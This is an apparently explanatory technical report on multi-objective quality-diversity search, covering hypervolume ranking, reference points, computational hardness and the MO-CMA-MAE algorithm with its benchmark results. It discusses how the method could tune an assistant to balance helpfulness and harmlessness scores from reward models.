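With 10 parameters and 31 solutions, each search took 1,500 to 6,600 evaluations to reach the front, or about 46,500 to 205,000 for all 31 together. After that, the remaining gap shrank by a constant factor per generation. The covariance matrices came to resemble those that CMA-ES learns on a single quadratic. Close to the front, the curvature of the hypervolume improvement is a combination of the two objectives' curvatures, plus terms from their slopes, which Touré and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation. CMA-ES can therefore learn a useful shape from the improvement even though neither objective alone determines the ranking.

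These experiments are good evidence that the ranking works, but they had two smooth objectives and few parameters, so they are weak evidence that it would work on text. Krause and colleagues tested more varied problems with a version of MO-CMA-ES that keeps every non-dominated solution. It came first of seven algorithms in the three-objective track of a 2016 competition, and second of seven in the two-objective track. It led both tracks on problems with up to 10 parameters but came second on those with 32 or more, which they attributed to poorly tuned settings.

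### How the ranking depends on units

Guevara and colleagues note that any strictly increasing change to a score leaves dominance the same, because it preserves every comparison. Such a change can alter hypervolume, however. The table shows how much hypervolume (6, 6) and (9, 1) add to the original three-solution front under different choices.

| Choice of units or reference point | Gain of (6, 6) | Gain of (9, 1) |
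|---|---|---|
| Original scores, reference point (0, 0) | 7 | 1 |
| Reference point (−7, −7) | 7 | 8 |
| First score stretched above 8, so that 9 becomes 16 | 7 | 8 |
| First score doubled | 14 | 2 |
| Both scores squeezed to between 0 and 1 by σ(score − 5) | 0.26 | 0.0005 |

Moving the reference point to (−7, −7) reverses the order. Neighbours on both sides bound the region that (6, 6) adds, so it stays the same. The region that (9, 1) adds is 1 wide and reaches down to the reference point, so its height grows from 1 to 8. Krause and colleagues call the choice of reference point "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason. Their algorithm picks the points at the ends of the front with a fixed probability instead of relying on the volume they add.

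Stretching the first score has the same effect without moving the reference point. Scores up to 8 keep their values and 9 is still the highest, so the dominance relations don't change, but the region that (9, 1) adds becomes 8 wide. The logistic function σ has the opposite effect. It compresses the ends of the scale, so (6, 6) adds about 500 times as much as (9, 1).

Doubling a score doesn't change the hypervolume ranking, because it doubles every volume. Dividing a score by its maximum doesn't change the ranking either, nor does adding a constant if the reference point moves with it. Rescaling can change the ranking in COMO-CMA-ES, because it scores dominated solutions by their distance to the edge of the covered region. For example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) are both 1 away from the edge. If the first score doubles, their distances become 2 and 1, so the solution that was at (3, 4) ranks higher.

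The reference point is hard to choose when the objectives are reward model scores. Zhao and Nikolaidis say that it usually lies slightly below the worst possible value of every objective. Objectives for a game map have a worst possible value, but the output of a typical reward model has no lower limit, and Bradley–Terry training leaves its zero arbitrary. If the developer sets the reference point far down to be safe, the solutions at the ends of the front gain the most hypervolume. The search then concentrates on assistants that are extremely helpful but barely harmless, or extremely harmless but barely helpful.

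The reward scores also have no upper limit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 8 beats one that scores 0 with a probability of 99.97%. Raising its score to 16 barely changes that probability, but it can add a lot of hypervolume. CMA-ES ranks solutions by their hypervolume improvement rather than by each score separately, so ranking no longer protects it from an extreme value in one score.

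The developer could convert each score to a win rate against a fixed set of responses. Win rates run from 0 to 1, so (0, 0) is a natural reference point. This removes the arbitrary zero and limits the effect of extreme values. But very good solutions that differ slightly get nearly the same win rate, so using win rates still expresses a preference about which improvements matter.

### The reference point as a minimum acceptable score

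A solution adds volume only if it is above the reference point on every objective, so the developer can use the reference point to set a minimum score. Suppose harmlessness below 3 is unacceptable and the reference point is (0, 3). Then (8, 2) covers nothing, and (9, 1) adds nothing however helpful it is, but (6, 6) still adds 6. The software has to check the margin on each objective separately, because multiplying two negative margins gives a positive volume.

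*APEX* used the untrained image generator as the reference point, so the hypervolume for one model is the product of its improvements on the four scores. Training only for legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 but lowered the distortion score from 4.07 to 4.06 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32, so that model's hypervolume was zero. The version with adjustable weights improved all four scores and had a hypervolume of 4.49, compared with 0.41 for equal fixed weights.

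For the assistant, the equivalent would be to measure every score relative to the original model on the same prompts, so that zero means no change. But a solution that falls even slightly below the reference point on any score adds no hypervolume, and a drop of 0.01 could easily be noise. Solutions just above the reference point on one score also add little. With the reference point at (0, 3), a solution at (9, 3.1) would add only 0.4 to the front's hypervolume, compared with 6.4 when the reference point is (0, 0). A developer looking for the most helpful assistant that is just acceptable should therefore put the reference point somewhat below the real minimum and discard unacceptable solutions afterwards.

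If no sample in the first generation reaches the floor, plain hypervolume improvement scores them all zero. The distance score in COMO-CMA-ES helps here too. On one of the stretched test problems, none of its searches found a solution beyond the reference point in its first 1,000 evaluations, but they later reached the front.

The floor applies to the average over prompts. An assistant can clear it comfortably and still give a few dangerous responses.

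### What happens with more objectives

Each added objective gives a solution another chance to avoid being dominated. The effect is easy to calculate for N random solutions whose scores on k objectives are independent. Sort the solutions by one objective, best first. The i-th solution is non-dominated if none of the solutions ahead of it beats it on all of the other k − 1 objectives. The average size of the front is therefore

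E_k(N) = Σ E_(k−1)(i) / i, summed over i from 1 to N, with E₁ = 1.

For 100 solutions, this gives the following values.

| Objectives | Average number of non-dominated solutions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With ten independent reward models, one solution rarely dominates another, so dominance can't rank most of them. If the objectives conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do, the front of non-dominated solutions is even larger. Hypervolume improvement can still order these solutions, but the order depends more on the units and the reference point as the number of objectives grows. Zhao and Nikolaidis also observe that, with many objectives, a search can keep making small improvements in cells it has already found and neglect the rest of the archive.

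The hypervolume also becomes slower to calculate. One exact method, called WFG, adds solutions one at a time and finds each solution's contribution by trimming the others to fit inside that solution's box. For (6, 6), the box has an area of 36. The other three solutions are trimmed to (2, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 2), which together cover 29, so (6, 6) contributes 7. Finding the 29 is another hypervolume problem, so the method repeats itself on smaller sets.

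*A Box Decomposition Algorithm to Compute the Hypervolume Indicator* (2015) proves that, for n solutions and p ≥ 4 objectives, the worst-case running time of the WFG algorithm is between about n^⌊p/2⌋ log n and n^(p−1). Ignoring constant factors, the worst case for 100 solutions is between tens of thousands and a million steps with four objectives, and between tens of billions and 10¹⁸ with ten. Exact algorithms need only about n log n steps for two or three objectives, so hypervolume is quick to compute in a search that scores helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

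Rounding can also make small improvements in volume hard to calculate. Ten scores that each reach 100 give volumes of up to 10²⁰, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so subtracting one such volume from another to find a small improvement may give a meaningless result. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend subtracting individual scores instead of volumes wherever possible.

### Which hardness results still stand

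Some of the theory about these running times depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

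*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) cites a proof that, if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, computing hypervolume exactly takes time at least n raised to a power that grows in proportion to the number of objectives, where n is the number of points. Without that hypothesis, the proof no longer supports this lower bound, which may still be true but needs another argument.

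Other hardness results don't depend on ETH. Bringmann and Friedrich (2008), in *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor*, proved that computing a solution's exact hypervolume contribution is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. They also proved that finding the solution that contributes least is NP-hard, even approximately. The two new 3-SAT algorithms don't affect these results because, although they can count satisfying assignments, they take more than polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no exact algorithm for either problem can run in time polynomial in both the number of solutions and the number of objectives.

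The refutation does not make hypervolume easier to compute in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

When a cell is full, the developer may want to keep only, say, ten solutions. Choosing the ten with the greatest joint hypervolume is NP-hard with three or more objectives. But picking one solution at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most hypervolume, always gives at least 63% of the greatest possible hypervolume. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that this works because each solution adds less to a fuller set.

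### Estimating volume by random sampling

Monte Carlo methods can estimate what (6, 6) adds by drawing random points uniformly from its 6-by-6 square and counting those that no existing solution covers. The share of uncovered points, multiplied by the square's area of 36, estimates the improvement. The true share is 7/36, or 19%, so the true improvement is 7. With 10,000 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, which is easily small enough to rank (6, 6) above a solution that adds 1.

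The number of objectives hardly affects this error, and each point only needs to be compared with the existing solutions. For 100 solutions and ten objectives, 10,000 points require at most 10 million comparisons between numbers, which takes little computation compared with generating 200 responses from a language model.

Sampling needs many points when the uncovered share is tiny, as it often is with many objectives. If the share is one in a million, the program needs about 100 million points to estimate it to within 10%. Cases like this reflect the theoretical hardness of approximation, but typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. Bringmann and Friedrich's algorithm for finding the smallest contributor handled benchmark problems with 10,000 solutions and 100 objectives within a few seconds.

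### Strongly correlated reward models

Reward models are not always independent objectives. Two helpfulness models trained on similar comparisons will rank most solutions the same way. If their rankings were identical, adding the second model would not change which solutions dominate which, so it would not enlarge the front.

Duplicating an objective changes the hypervolumes. Suppose a developer adds an exact copy of the helpfulness score as a third objective, with all reference values at zero. Each box then has a base of helpfulness times helpfulness, so the three-objective hypervolume equals the two-objective one with the helpfulness score squared. If the original front's highest score on each objective is 8, the points (9, 1) and (1, 9), with helpfulness listed first, each add 1 to the hypervolume before the change. Afterwards, (9, 1) adds (81 − 64) × 1 = 17, while (1, 9) still adds 1.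 The copy unintentionally makes the search strongly favour extreme helpfulness.

Reward models that agree almost perfectly cause another problem, because their small disagreements look like trade-offs. If one solution scores 8.00 and 8.01 and another scores 8.01 and 8.00, neither dominates the other, so the archive would keep both. Together their hypervolume is only about 0.1% larger than that of either alone, but a cell can fill up with such pairs, and the differences may be just noise.

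Guerreiro and colleagues mention methods that reduce the number of objectives before the search, mainly to save computation. With reward models, the stronger reason to do this is to stop one quality from counting twice. The developer could score a varied sample of solutions with every model, find groups of models that rank the sample in nearly the same order, and replace each group's scores with their average. The sample should include unusual solutions, since models that rank ordinary solutions similarly may rank the extreme ones the search will produce differently.

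## How does MO-CMA-MAE build an archive of Pareto sets?

MO-CMA-MAE gives every cell of an archive its own Pareto set and uses CMA-ES to look for solutions that would increase their cells' hypervolume. It also gives solutions less credit in places the search has already visited, so that the search moves on to other places. Most of these ideas come from the earlier algorithms MAP-Elites, CMA-ME, CMA-MAE and MOME.

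### From random changes to CMA-ES

MAP-Elites first evaluates a batch of random solutions and puts each into the cell that matches its measures. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a randomly altered copy of the solution there and evaluates the copy. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy fills it. Otherwise, the copy replaces the existing solution only if the copy has a higher objective.

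An altered copy may belong in a different cell from the original. For example, altering a casual assistant that gives medium-length replies may produce a formal one that gives short replies. Progress in one cell can therefore give others better starting points. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* cites an experiment in which this shared search found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

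The random changes have a fixed typical size and no preferred direction. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) explain why that can leave much of an archive empty in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. Suppose a measure is the average of 100 parameters, each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. About 95% of the averages will fall between 0.44 and 0.56. An average near 0 or 1 requires moving nearly all 100 parameters in the same direction, which undirected changes rarely do.

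Their algorithm, CMA-ME, replaces the random changes with several CMA-ES searches, called emitters, that share one archive. The kind of emitter that later algorithms built on ranks each solution x by its improvement over the solution already in its cell:

Δ = f(x) − f(occupant), or Δ = f(x) if the cell is empty.

Solutions that fill an empty cell rank above those that improve a filled one. CMA-ES updates its distribution from this ranking, which shifts it towards parameter changes that improve the archive, either by raising the objective or by reaching new measure values. If no solution in a generation improves the archive, the emitter restarts from one of its existing solutions, chosen at random.

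CMA-ME doesn't always do better than random changes. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) compared it with basic MAP-Elites, which makes random changes, on problems with 1,000 parameters. On a simulated arm, CMA-ME filled 57% of the cells and basic MAP-Elites filled 8%. On a problem much like the averaging example, both filled about 1%, while a version of MAP-Elites that also takes steps along the line between two stored solutions filled 14%.

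### A threshold that rises slowly

Zhao and Nikolaidis describe a weakness of CMA-ME that could contribute to results like this. Each solution that enters a cell immediately becomes the baseline for scoring the next. Later solutions are scored only on their small improvements over that baseline, so CMA-ES tends to abandon the cell too early.

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) introduced CMA-MAE, which compares each solution with a separate threshold t instead of with the cell's occupant. A solution enters if f(x) is above t, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards its score:

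t ← (1 − α) t + α f(x).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If the threshold t starts at 0 and α is 0.1, a solution that scores 10 earns 10 and raises t to 1. A second solution with the same score earns 9, and a third earns 8.1. A solution therefore earns less in a cell the search has visited often than in one it has rarely visited, even if both cells contain equally good solutions.

With α = 1, the threshold becomes the new score, much as in CMA-ME. With α = 0, it never changes, so if all the thresholds start equal, only the objective affects the ranking and the search is ordinary CMA-ES. The 2022 paper includes a proof that values of α between 0 and 1 blend the two smoothly.

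All solutions in a cell have the same threshold, so a small change in a measure doesn't affect the threshold unless it moves the solution into another cell. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) replaces the stored thresholds with a neural network that predicts one from the exact measure values. Two solutions with similar measures then get slightly different thresholds, which CMA-ES can use to rank them. This method handles a single objective, whereas MO-CMA-MAE handles several but still stores its thresholds by cell.

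### Pareto sets without CMA-ES

*Multi-Objective Quality Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Richard and colleagues, 2022) introduced MOME, which extends MAP-Elites by storing a Pareto set in each cell. MOME still searches with random changes. At each step, it picks cells at random, takes a random solution from each, and either alters one solution (mutation) or mixes two (crossover). The archive can shrink because one new solution may replace several that it dominates.

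Pierrot and colleagues judge the whole archive by its MOQD-score, the sum of its cells' hypervolumes. If two of the assistant's six cells have hypervolumes of 37 and 16 and the rest are empty, the MOQD-score is 53 and the coverage is 33%.

When a cell is full, the original MOME removes a random solution to make room. Janmohamed, Pierrot and Cully (2023), in *Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity through Gradient Assistance*, point out that this can delete the solution at one end of a front. Choosing parents uniformly also makes crowded parts of a front more crowded, because they contain more solutions and so produce more offspring.

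They address both with crowding distance, the average distance from a solution to its two neighbours on the front, measured by summing the differences in each objective. Their version of MOME picks isolated solutions as parents more often and removes the most crowded one when a cell is over its limit. They also added policy gradients to MOME in their tests on four simulated robots. Crowding alone gave a higher MOQD-score than gradients alone on one robot and a lower one on two others.

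### One generation of MO-CMA-MAE

MO-CMA-MAE replaces MOME's random changes with CMA-ES emitters, and CMA-MAE's threshold with a front. Each cell e has a set of stored solutions, P_e, and a threshold front, T_e. The threshold front contains only points in objective space, with no solutions attached. Both start empty. Each emitter then repeats these steps, with λ solutions per generation:

1. Draw a solution x from the emitter's normal distribution.
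2. Evaluate x to get its objectives f(x) and measures m(x).
3. Find the cell e that matches m(x).
4. Compute Φ = HVI(f(x), T_e), the hypervolume that x would add to the threshold front.
5. If Φ is above zero, add x to P_e and remove the solutions it dominates. Find a discount d between 0 and 1, add the point d·f(x) to T_e, and remove the threshold points that it dominates. If the cell is over its size limit, trim it.
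6. After λ solutions, rank them by Φ and update the emitter's mean, step size and covariance matrix.
7. If a restart condition holds, restart from a solution in the archive, with a round cloud of the original width.

Step 4 measures solutions in new cells and better trade-offs in occupied cells on the same scale. Suppose that one cell's threshold front contains (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2), and that the reference point is (0, 0). A new solution at (6, 6) would be a strong improvement there, adding 7 to the hypervolume. A solution at (4, 4) in an empty cell adds its whole box, 16, so it ranks higher. Unlike in CMA-ME, however, an empty cell does not guarantee a high rank. A solution at (2, 2) in an empty cell adds 4 and ranks below (6, 6).

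The threshold front can change after each solution, not just at the end of a generation. So if two solutions in a batch have the same scores and fall in the same cell, the first one processed gets more credit.

MO-CMA-MAE gives a score of zero to every solution that the threshold front dominates, because it does not use COMO-CMA-ES's distance score to separate them. These ties are less common because the threshold front lags behind the best solutions in its cell, so a solution can score above zero without beating them.

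The lag also lets dominated solutions into the archive. If a cell contains (4, 4) and its threshold point is still at (1.26, 1.26), a solution at (3, 3) scores 9 − 1.6 = 7.4 and enters. The pseudocode removes solutions that the newcomer dominates but does not check whether a stored solution dominates the newcomer. Someone who follows it literally should remove dominated solutions from each cell before using the archive.

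### How the discount search raises the threshold front

A threshold front can't move by CMA-MAE's simple average because it is a set of points, so MO-CMA-MAE adds a scaled-down copy of each new solution's scores. Scaling both scores by the same discount d preserves their ratio, so the copy represents the same trade-off at a lower level. The algorithm chooses d so that the copy adds a fraction α of what the full scores would add:

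HVI(d·f(x), T_e) ≈ α · HVI(f(x), T_e).

Suppose a solution at (4, 4) enters an empty cell with α = 0.1. Its copy should cover 10% of 16, or 1.6. A copy at (4d, 4d) covers 16d², so d is √0.1, or about 0.316, and the threshold point is about (1.26, 1.26). If the search then finds another solution at (4, 4), that solution scores 16 − 1.6 = 14.4. The threshold front should then gain 10% of 14.4, or 1.44, and the process repeats with later solutions.

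| Insertions of (4, 4) so far | Threshold point | What the next (4, 4) earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 16 |
| 1 | (1.26, 1.26) | 14.4 |
| 2 | (1.74, 1.74) | 12.96 |
| 8 | (3.02, 3.02) | 6.89 |

The box of each copy lies inside the box of the full solution, so the next identical solution loses exactly the volume that the threshold front gains. After k insertions, the solution earns (1 − α)ᵏ times its original amount. This holds for any number of objectives and any shape of front, as long as no other solution enters the cell.

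When the threshold front has several points, MO-CMA-MAE finds d by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. For example, the copy of (6, 6) should add 0.7 to the front of (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2). The search starts at d = 0.5, which puts the copy at (3, 3). That point is inside the covered region and adds nothing, so d must be larger. At d = 0.75 the copy still adds nothing. At d = 0.875 it is at (5.25, 5.25) and adds 1.56, which is too much. The search converges on d = 0.852, so (5.11, 5.11) replaces (5, 5) on the threshold front.

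The bisection stops when the added volume is at most 0.001 below the target, and it never accepts a volume above the target. Zhao and Nikolaidis chose this one-sided rule because the threshold front can't normally move back, so a copy placed too high would exclude solutions that might still be useful in that cell. Each trial value of d requires another hypervolume calculation. With two objectives on a scale from 0 to 100, one insertion takes at most about 25 of these calculations. They report that hypervolume was the main computational bottleneck in their experiments, where evaluations took little compute.

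### Why the search moves on

After a solution scoring (4, 4) enters a cell, a second solution with the same scores earns 14.4 there, but would earn 16 in an empty neighbouring cell. If a few samples land across the border, they rank first and CMA-ES moves its mean towards them. This works without giving CMA-ES the locations of the cells, as long as the parameter changes that lead to a new cell rank well.

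If no empty cells are within reach, improving a filled one becomes more attractive. At first, (4, 4) ranks above the strong improvement at (6, 6). After eight insertions, the order reverses because (4, 4) scores 6.89 and (6, 6) scores 7.

The threshold front, unlike a single threshold for the whole cell, also moves the search between trade-offs within a cell. Suppose an assistant that scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness has been added eight times to an initially empty cell. The threshold point is then at about (6.04, 1.51), and another solution at (8, 2) would score an improvement of 6.89. A solution at (2, 8) would score 13, because it overlaps the region already covered by an area of only 3.

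### Learning rates near zero and one

The learning rate determines how many similar solutions a cell receives before the search favours other cells. The table repeats the (4, 4) example with different rates.

| Learning rate α | Earned by the second (4, 4) | Earned after eight insertions | Insertions until it earns less than 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 41 |
| 0.06 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 14 |
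| 0.1 | 14.4 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zhao and Nikolaidis used a rate of 0.1 in their main experiments and also tested the other five rates on a pair of smooth functions with 100 parameters. The search explored poorly at 0.02 and at 1, but they found it reasonably robust to rates in between.

At α = 0.02, CMA-ES was still sampling near its starting cell after thousands of samples there. The table suggests that 41 repeats of one solution should be enough to make other cells attractive, but that model is too simple. Real samples differ in their trade-offs and the search keeps finding higher scores, so each new combination covers some volume that a slow threshold front has not reached. If α were zero, the threshold front would never rise. Every solution would earn the product of its scores, and the search would become ordinary CMA-ES with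 that product as its only objective.

With a learning rate of 1, the threshold front is as high as the cell's real front. A second solution scoring (4, 4) receives no improvement score, so CMA-ES soon has to search elsewhere. Coverage grew fast at first but had stalled by the time most samples near the known cells added little or nothing. When every solution in a batch scores zero, CMA-ES has no direction in which to continue.

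### Trimming and restarts

Zhao and Nikolaidis limited each cell to ten solutions in their main experiments. When a cell exceeds its limit, MO-CMA-MAE removes the solution with the smallest crowding distance, a measure taken from Janmohamed and colleagues. They give the solutions at the two ends an infinite distance so that they always stay. Suppose a cell has room for three solutions and contains (2, 8), (5, 5), (5.5, 4.5) and (8, 2). The distances from (5, 5) to its two neighbours are 6 and 1, which average 3.5. The distances from (5.5, 4.5) to its neighbours are 1 and 5, which average 3, so MO-CMA-MAE removes (5.5, 4.5).

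This rule can remove more hypervolume than necessary. In a front of (1, 9), (7, 8), (8, 7) and (9, 1), each end contributes 1 and each middle solution contributes 6, but the rule always keeps both ends and removes one of the middle two. For an assistant, the cell could lose a good compromise and keep a setting that scores high on helpfulness but low on harmlessness.

Trimming also shrinks the threshold front, which reopens part of the objective space. CMA-ES can then receive the same credit repeatedly for finding a solution there that trimming later removes. The guarantee that hypervolume never falls would rule out such cycles, but it does not cover trimming. Zhao and Nikolaidis therefore restart an emitter when one of its solutions lands in a cell with more than ten times the average number of visits.

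With the 1,000 cells used in the paper, the rule applies to any cell with more than 1% of all visits. With ten cells or fewer, it can never apply, because even a cell that received every visit would have at most ten times the average. The assistant's archive has six cells, so it would need a finer grid or a different rule.

An emitter can also restart for the usual CMA-ES reasons, such as a lack of progress or a badly distorted covariance matrix. Every restart discards the learned covariance matrix. With 30 parameters and the default settings, CMA-ES needs about 144 generations to replace most of that matrix, so an emitter that restarts every few dozen generations will sample from a nearly round distribution. Zhao and Nikolaidis also tested a version with no size limit and no restart rule based on visits. It did slightly worse on one test problem, but not significantly, so visit-based restarts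 do not account for most of the exploration.

### Negative scores break the discount

Multiplying scores by a discount moves a point towards (0, 0). This lowers the scores only if they are positive, and it moves the point towards the reference point only if the reference point is also at (0, 0). Zhao and Nikolaidis met both conditions by mapping every objective to a scale from 0 to 100 and setting the reference point to zero. In the simulated arm, for example, the raw objectives ran from −6.58 to 0, so the mapping turned −6.58 into 0 and 0 into 100.

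Raw reward model scores can easily be negative. Suppose an assistant in an empty cell scores (−2, −1), and the reference point is (−5, −5). Its hypervolume is 3 × 4 = 12, so with α = 0.1 the discounted copy should cover 1.2. Halving the scores gives (−1, −0.5), which is better on both objectives and covers 4 × 4.5 = 18. Multiplying by a smaller factor increases the hypervolume further, up to 25 when the factor is zero and the copy is at (0, 0).

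No discount between 0 and 1 brings the copy down to 1.2, so the bisection as Zhao and Nikolaidis wrote it would run forever. Limiting the number of steps would stop the loop but leave the threshold point very close to (0, 0). The cell would then reject any later solution with two clearly negative scores, including one identical to the solution it had just accepted.

Discounting can also fail for positive scores if the reference point is below zero. With the reference point at (−5, −5), a solution at (4, 4) has a hypervolume improvement of 81 in an empty cell, and its discounted copy should cover 8.1. But the copy covers 25 even with a discount of zero.

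The repair is to discount each score's distance above the reference point r instead of the score itself:

threshold point = r + d · (f(x) − r).

For (−2, −1), the distances from the reference point r are 3 and 4. A discount of 0.316 reduces them to 0.95 and 1.26, which gives an area of 1.2, as intended. In the original units, the threshold point is (−4.05, −3.74), below the solution on both objectives. Subtracting r from every score before the search and using zero as the reference point has the same effect and leaves every hypervolume unchanged.

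The developer still has to choose r. Janmohamed and colleagues used the lowest values they had observed for each objective. For the assistant, the developer would first score a varied sample of solutions, then set r slightly below the lowest score for each objective. Later solutions may fall below r, and clipping their scores to r or discarding them would ensure that they add no hypervolume. The value of r should stay fixed during the search, because changing it would change how much hypervolume the same scores add.

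Shifting the objectives does not change their scale, which also matters because the bisection's tolerance of 0.001 is an absolute volume. Suppose both objectives are win rates between 0 and 1. A solution that adds 0.01 to its cell should then raise the threshold front's hypervolume by 0.001. But the bisection can accept a copy that adds nothing, because the error is within the tolerance. The threshold front then stays where it was, and the same solution can score 0.01 again and again. Multiplying the win rates by 100 avoids this, as does setting the tolerance to a small fraction of each target.

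Lowering r also makes the search favour new cells more strongly. With r at (0, 0), a solution at (4, 4) in an empty cell earns 16, and it takes eight insertions for that reward to fall below the 7 that (6, 6) earns in the filled cell. With r at (−5, −5), the solution at (4, 4) earns 81 and its reward takes 24 insertions to fall below 7, which is still what (6, 6) earns. A developer who lowers r to be safe makes the search spend longer on mediocre solutions in new cells, and may need a higher learning rate to compensate.

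## How well has MO-CMA-MAE worked, and what would it cost with a language model?

Zhao and Nikolaidis tested MO-CMA-MAE on four problems, each with two objectives and two measures. It beat MOME, the strongest competing method, on two and tied with it on the other two. Repeating one of the larger runs with a small language model would cost about $5,000 at 2026 prices.

### The four test problems

Three of the problems have 100 parameters and exact formulas for the scores. In the first, called sphere, the two objectives are closeness to the point where every parameter is 4 and closeness to the point where every parameter is −4. The measures are roughly the sums of the first 50 and the last 50 parameters. The best trade-offs lie on the straight line between the two points, where the two sums are equal, so a search for high scores alone leaves most of the archive empty. The second problem, Rastrigin,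 adds ripples that create many local peaks in both objectives. The third simulates an arm with 100 joints. Its measures are the coordinates of the arm's tip, and its objectives favour similar angles within each half of the arm.

The fourth problem is the kitchen game Overcooked. The search varies the inputs of a neural network that draws maps. A repair program makes each map playable, and two simulated cooks play it. The objectives are difficulty and emptiness. The measures compare how many ingredients and how many plates each cook picked up.

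Zhao and Nikolaidis ran five trials each of MO-CMA-MAE and four other algorithms: MOME with crowding, NSGA-II, SMS-EMOA and an altered COMO-CMA-ES. The original COMO-CMA-ES runs one CMA-ES search per stored solution, which would have meant thousands of searches, so they changed it so that a few searches supply samples to a shared front. The archive had 1,000 cells with up to ten solutions each. Each algorithm made 900,000 evaluations on each of the first three problems. On Overcooked, each one tried 80,000 maps and simulated every map four times.

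The table gives the average MOQD-score in millions, with coverage in brackets. Both objectives run from 0 to 100, so the maximum hypervolume is 10,000 for one cell and the maximum score for the whole archive is 10 million.

| Algorithm | Sphere | Rastrigin | Arm | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-CMA-MAE | 4.59 (57%) | 4.52 (63%) | 8.10 (81%) | 2.32 (44%) |
| MOME | 3.69 (45%) | 1.19 (16%) | 7.99 (80%) | 2.26 (44%) |
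| NSGA-II | 1.02 (13%) | 0.23 (3%) | 6.79 (68%) | 1.94 (39%) |
| SMS-EMOA | 0.88 (11%) | 0.82 (11%) | 6.45 (65%) | 1.54 (33%) |
| COMO-CMA-ES (altered) | 0.64 (8%) | 0.27 (4%) | 0.71 (7%) | 0.06 (1%) |

MO-CMA-MAE had a statistically significant lead over every rival on sphere and Rastrigin. Its small lead over MOME on arm and Overcooked was not statistically significant, though both beat the other three algorithms there.

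### Where the advantage came from

MOME is the main comparison because it is the only other algorithm designed to fill cells. The low scores of the other three mostly confirm that algorithms not designed to look for variety don't find much. The altered COMO-CMA-ES is still informative because it also combines CMA-ES with hypervolume. Its coverage on the arm was 7%, against 81% for MO-CMA-MAE, which suggests how much the archive and the threshold fronts contribute.

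MO-CMA-MAE beat MOME by filling more cells. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives an average hypervolume of about 8,000 for MO-CMA-MAE and 8,200 for MOME on sphere, and about 7,200 and 7,400 on Rastrigin. The comparison is slightly unfair to MO-CMA-MAE, since the extra cells it reached may have had lower attainable scores. But these averages give no sign that CMA-ES found better trade-offs within a cell. On sphere, only MO-CMA-MAE reached the two cells at the ends of the line, where one objective is at its best.

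The gap on Rastrigin is harder to explain. Rastrigin uses the same measures as sphere, and MOME accepts any solution into an empty cell, so it is not obvious why ripples in the objectives should cut MOME's coverage from 45% to 16%. MOME's settings may be partly responsible. The ripples are one unit apart, while MOME's undirected changes had a standard deviation of 0.05 per parameter. MOME could also take longer steps along the line between two stored solutions, though. Zhao and Nikolaidis list one setting per algorithm for these problems and describe no tuning, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, ran a grid search over the main settings of each rival on two of their benchmarks. MOME might do better on Rastrigin with similar tuning.

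The tie on the arm is weak evidence about how the two algorithms compare, because both had almost no room to improve. The cells they filled had an average score of over 9,900 out of 10,000. The arm's tip can reach any point in a disc, which covers 79% of the square around it. If the cells were spread evenly over that square, both algorithms filled nearly every cell the arm could reach.

### Three objectives

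Zhao and Nikolaidis also compared MO-CMA-MAE with MOME on versions of sphere and Rastrigin with a third objective, closeness to the point where every parameter is zero. They plotted the results but did not include them in their significance tests.

These runs test less than they seem to. For any number x,

x² = ½[(x − 4)² + (x + 4)²] − 16.

The third sphere objective is therefore the average of the other two plus a constant. The same is true on Rastrigin, because the shifts are whole numbers and the ripples in all three objectives line up. If one solution is at least as good as another on the first two objectives, it is also at least as good on the third, so the third objective adds no new conflict. It does change how much volume each solution adds, much as a duplicated reward model would. Three reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour would conflict in ways that these objectives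 do not.

Zhao and Nikolaidis say the method's main limit is the computation needed to calculate hypervolume, which restricts the search to a few objectives. They suggest estimating the hypervolume by random sampling or with a neural network.

### Overcooked and reward models

The three formula problems are much easier to work with than reward models. Each evaluation takes almost no computation, and the same parameters always get the same scores. The scores are also exactly what the search is meant to maximise, whereas a reward model only approximates what people want.

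The formula scores also have limits that one can calculate in advance, and reward model scores usually don't. Even these limits are easy to get wrong. Zhao and Nikolaidis give 3,893.76 as the largest value on sphere, but that would cap every cell's hypervolume at about 5,800, and the reported average is about 8,000. A limit of about 20,278, the largest possible squared distance, fits the results.

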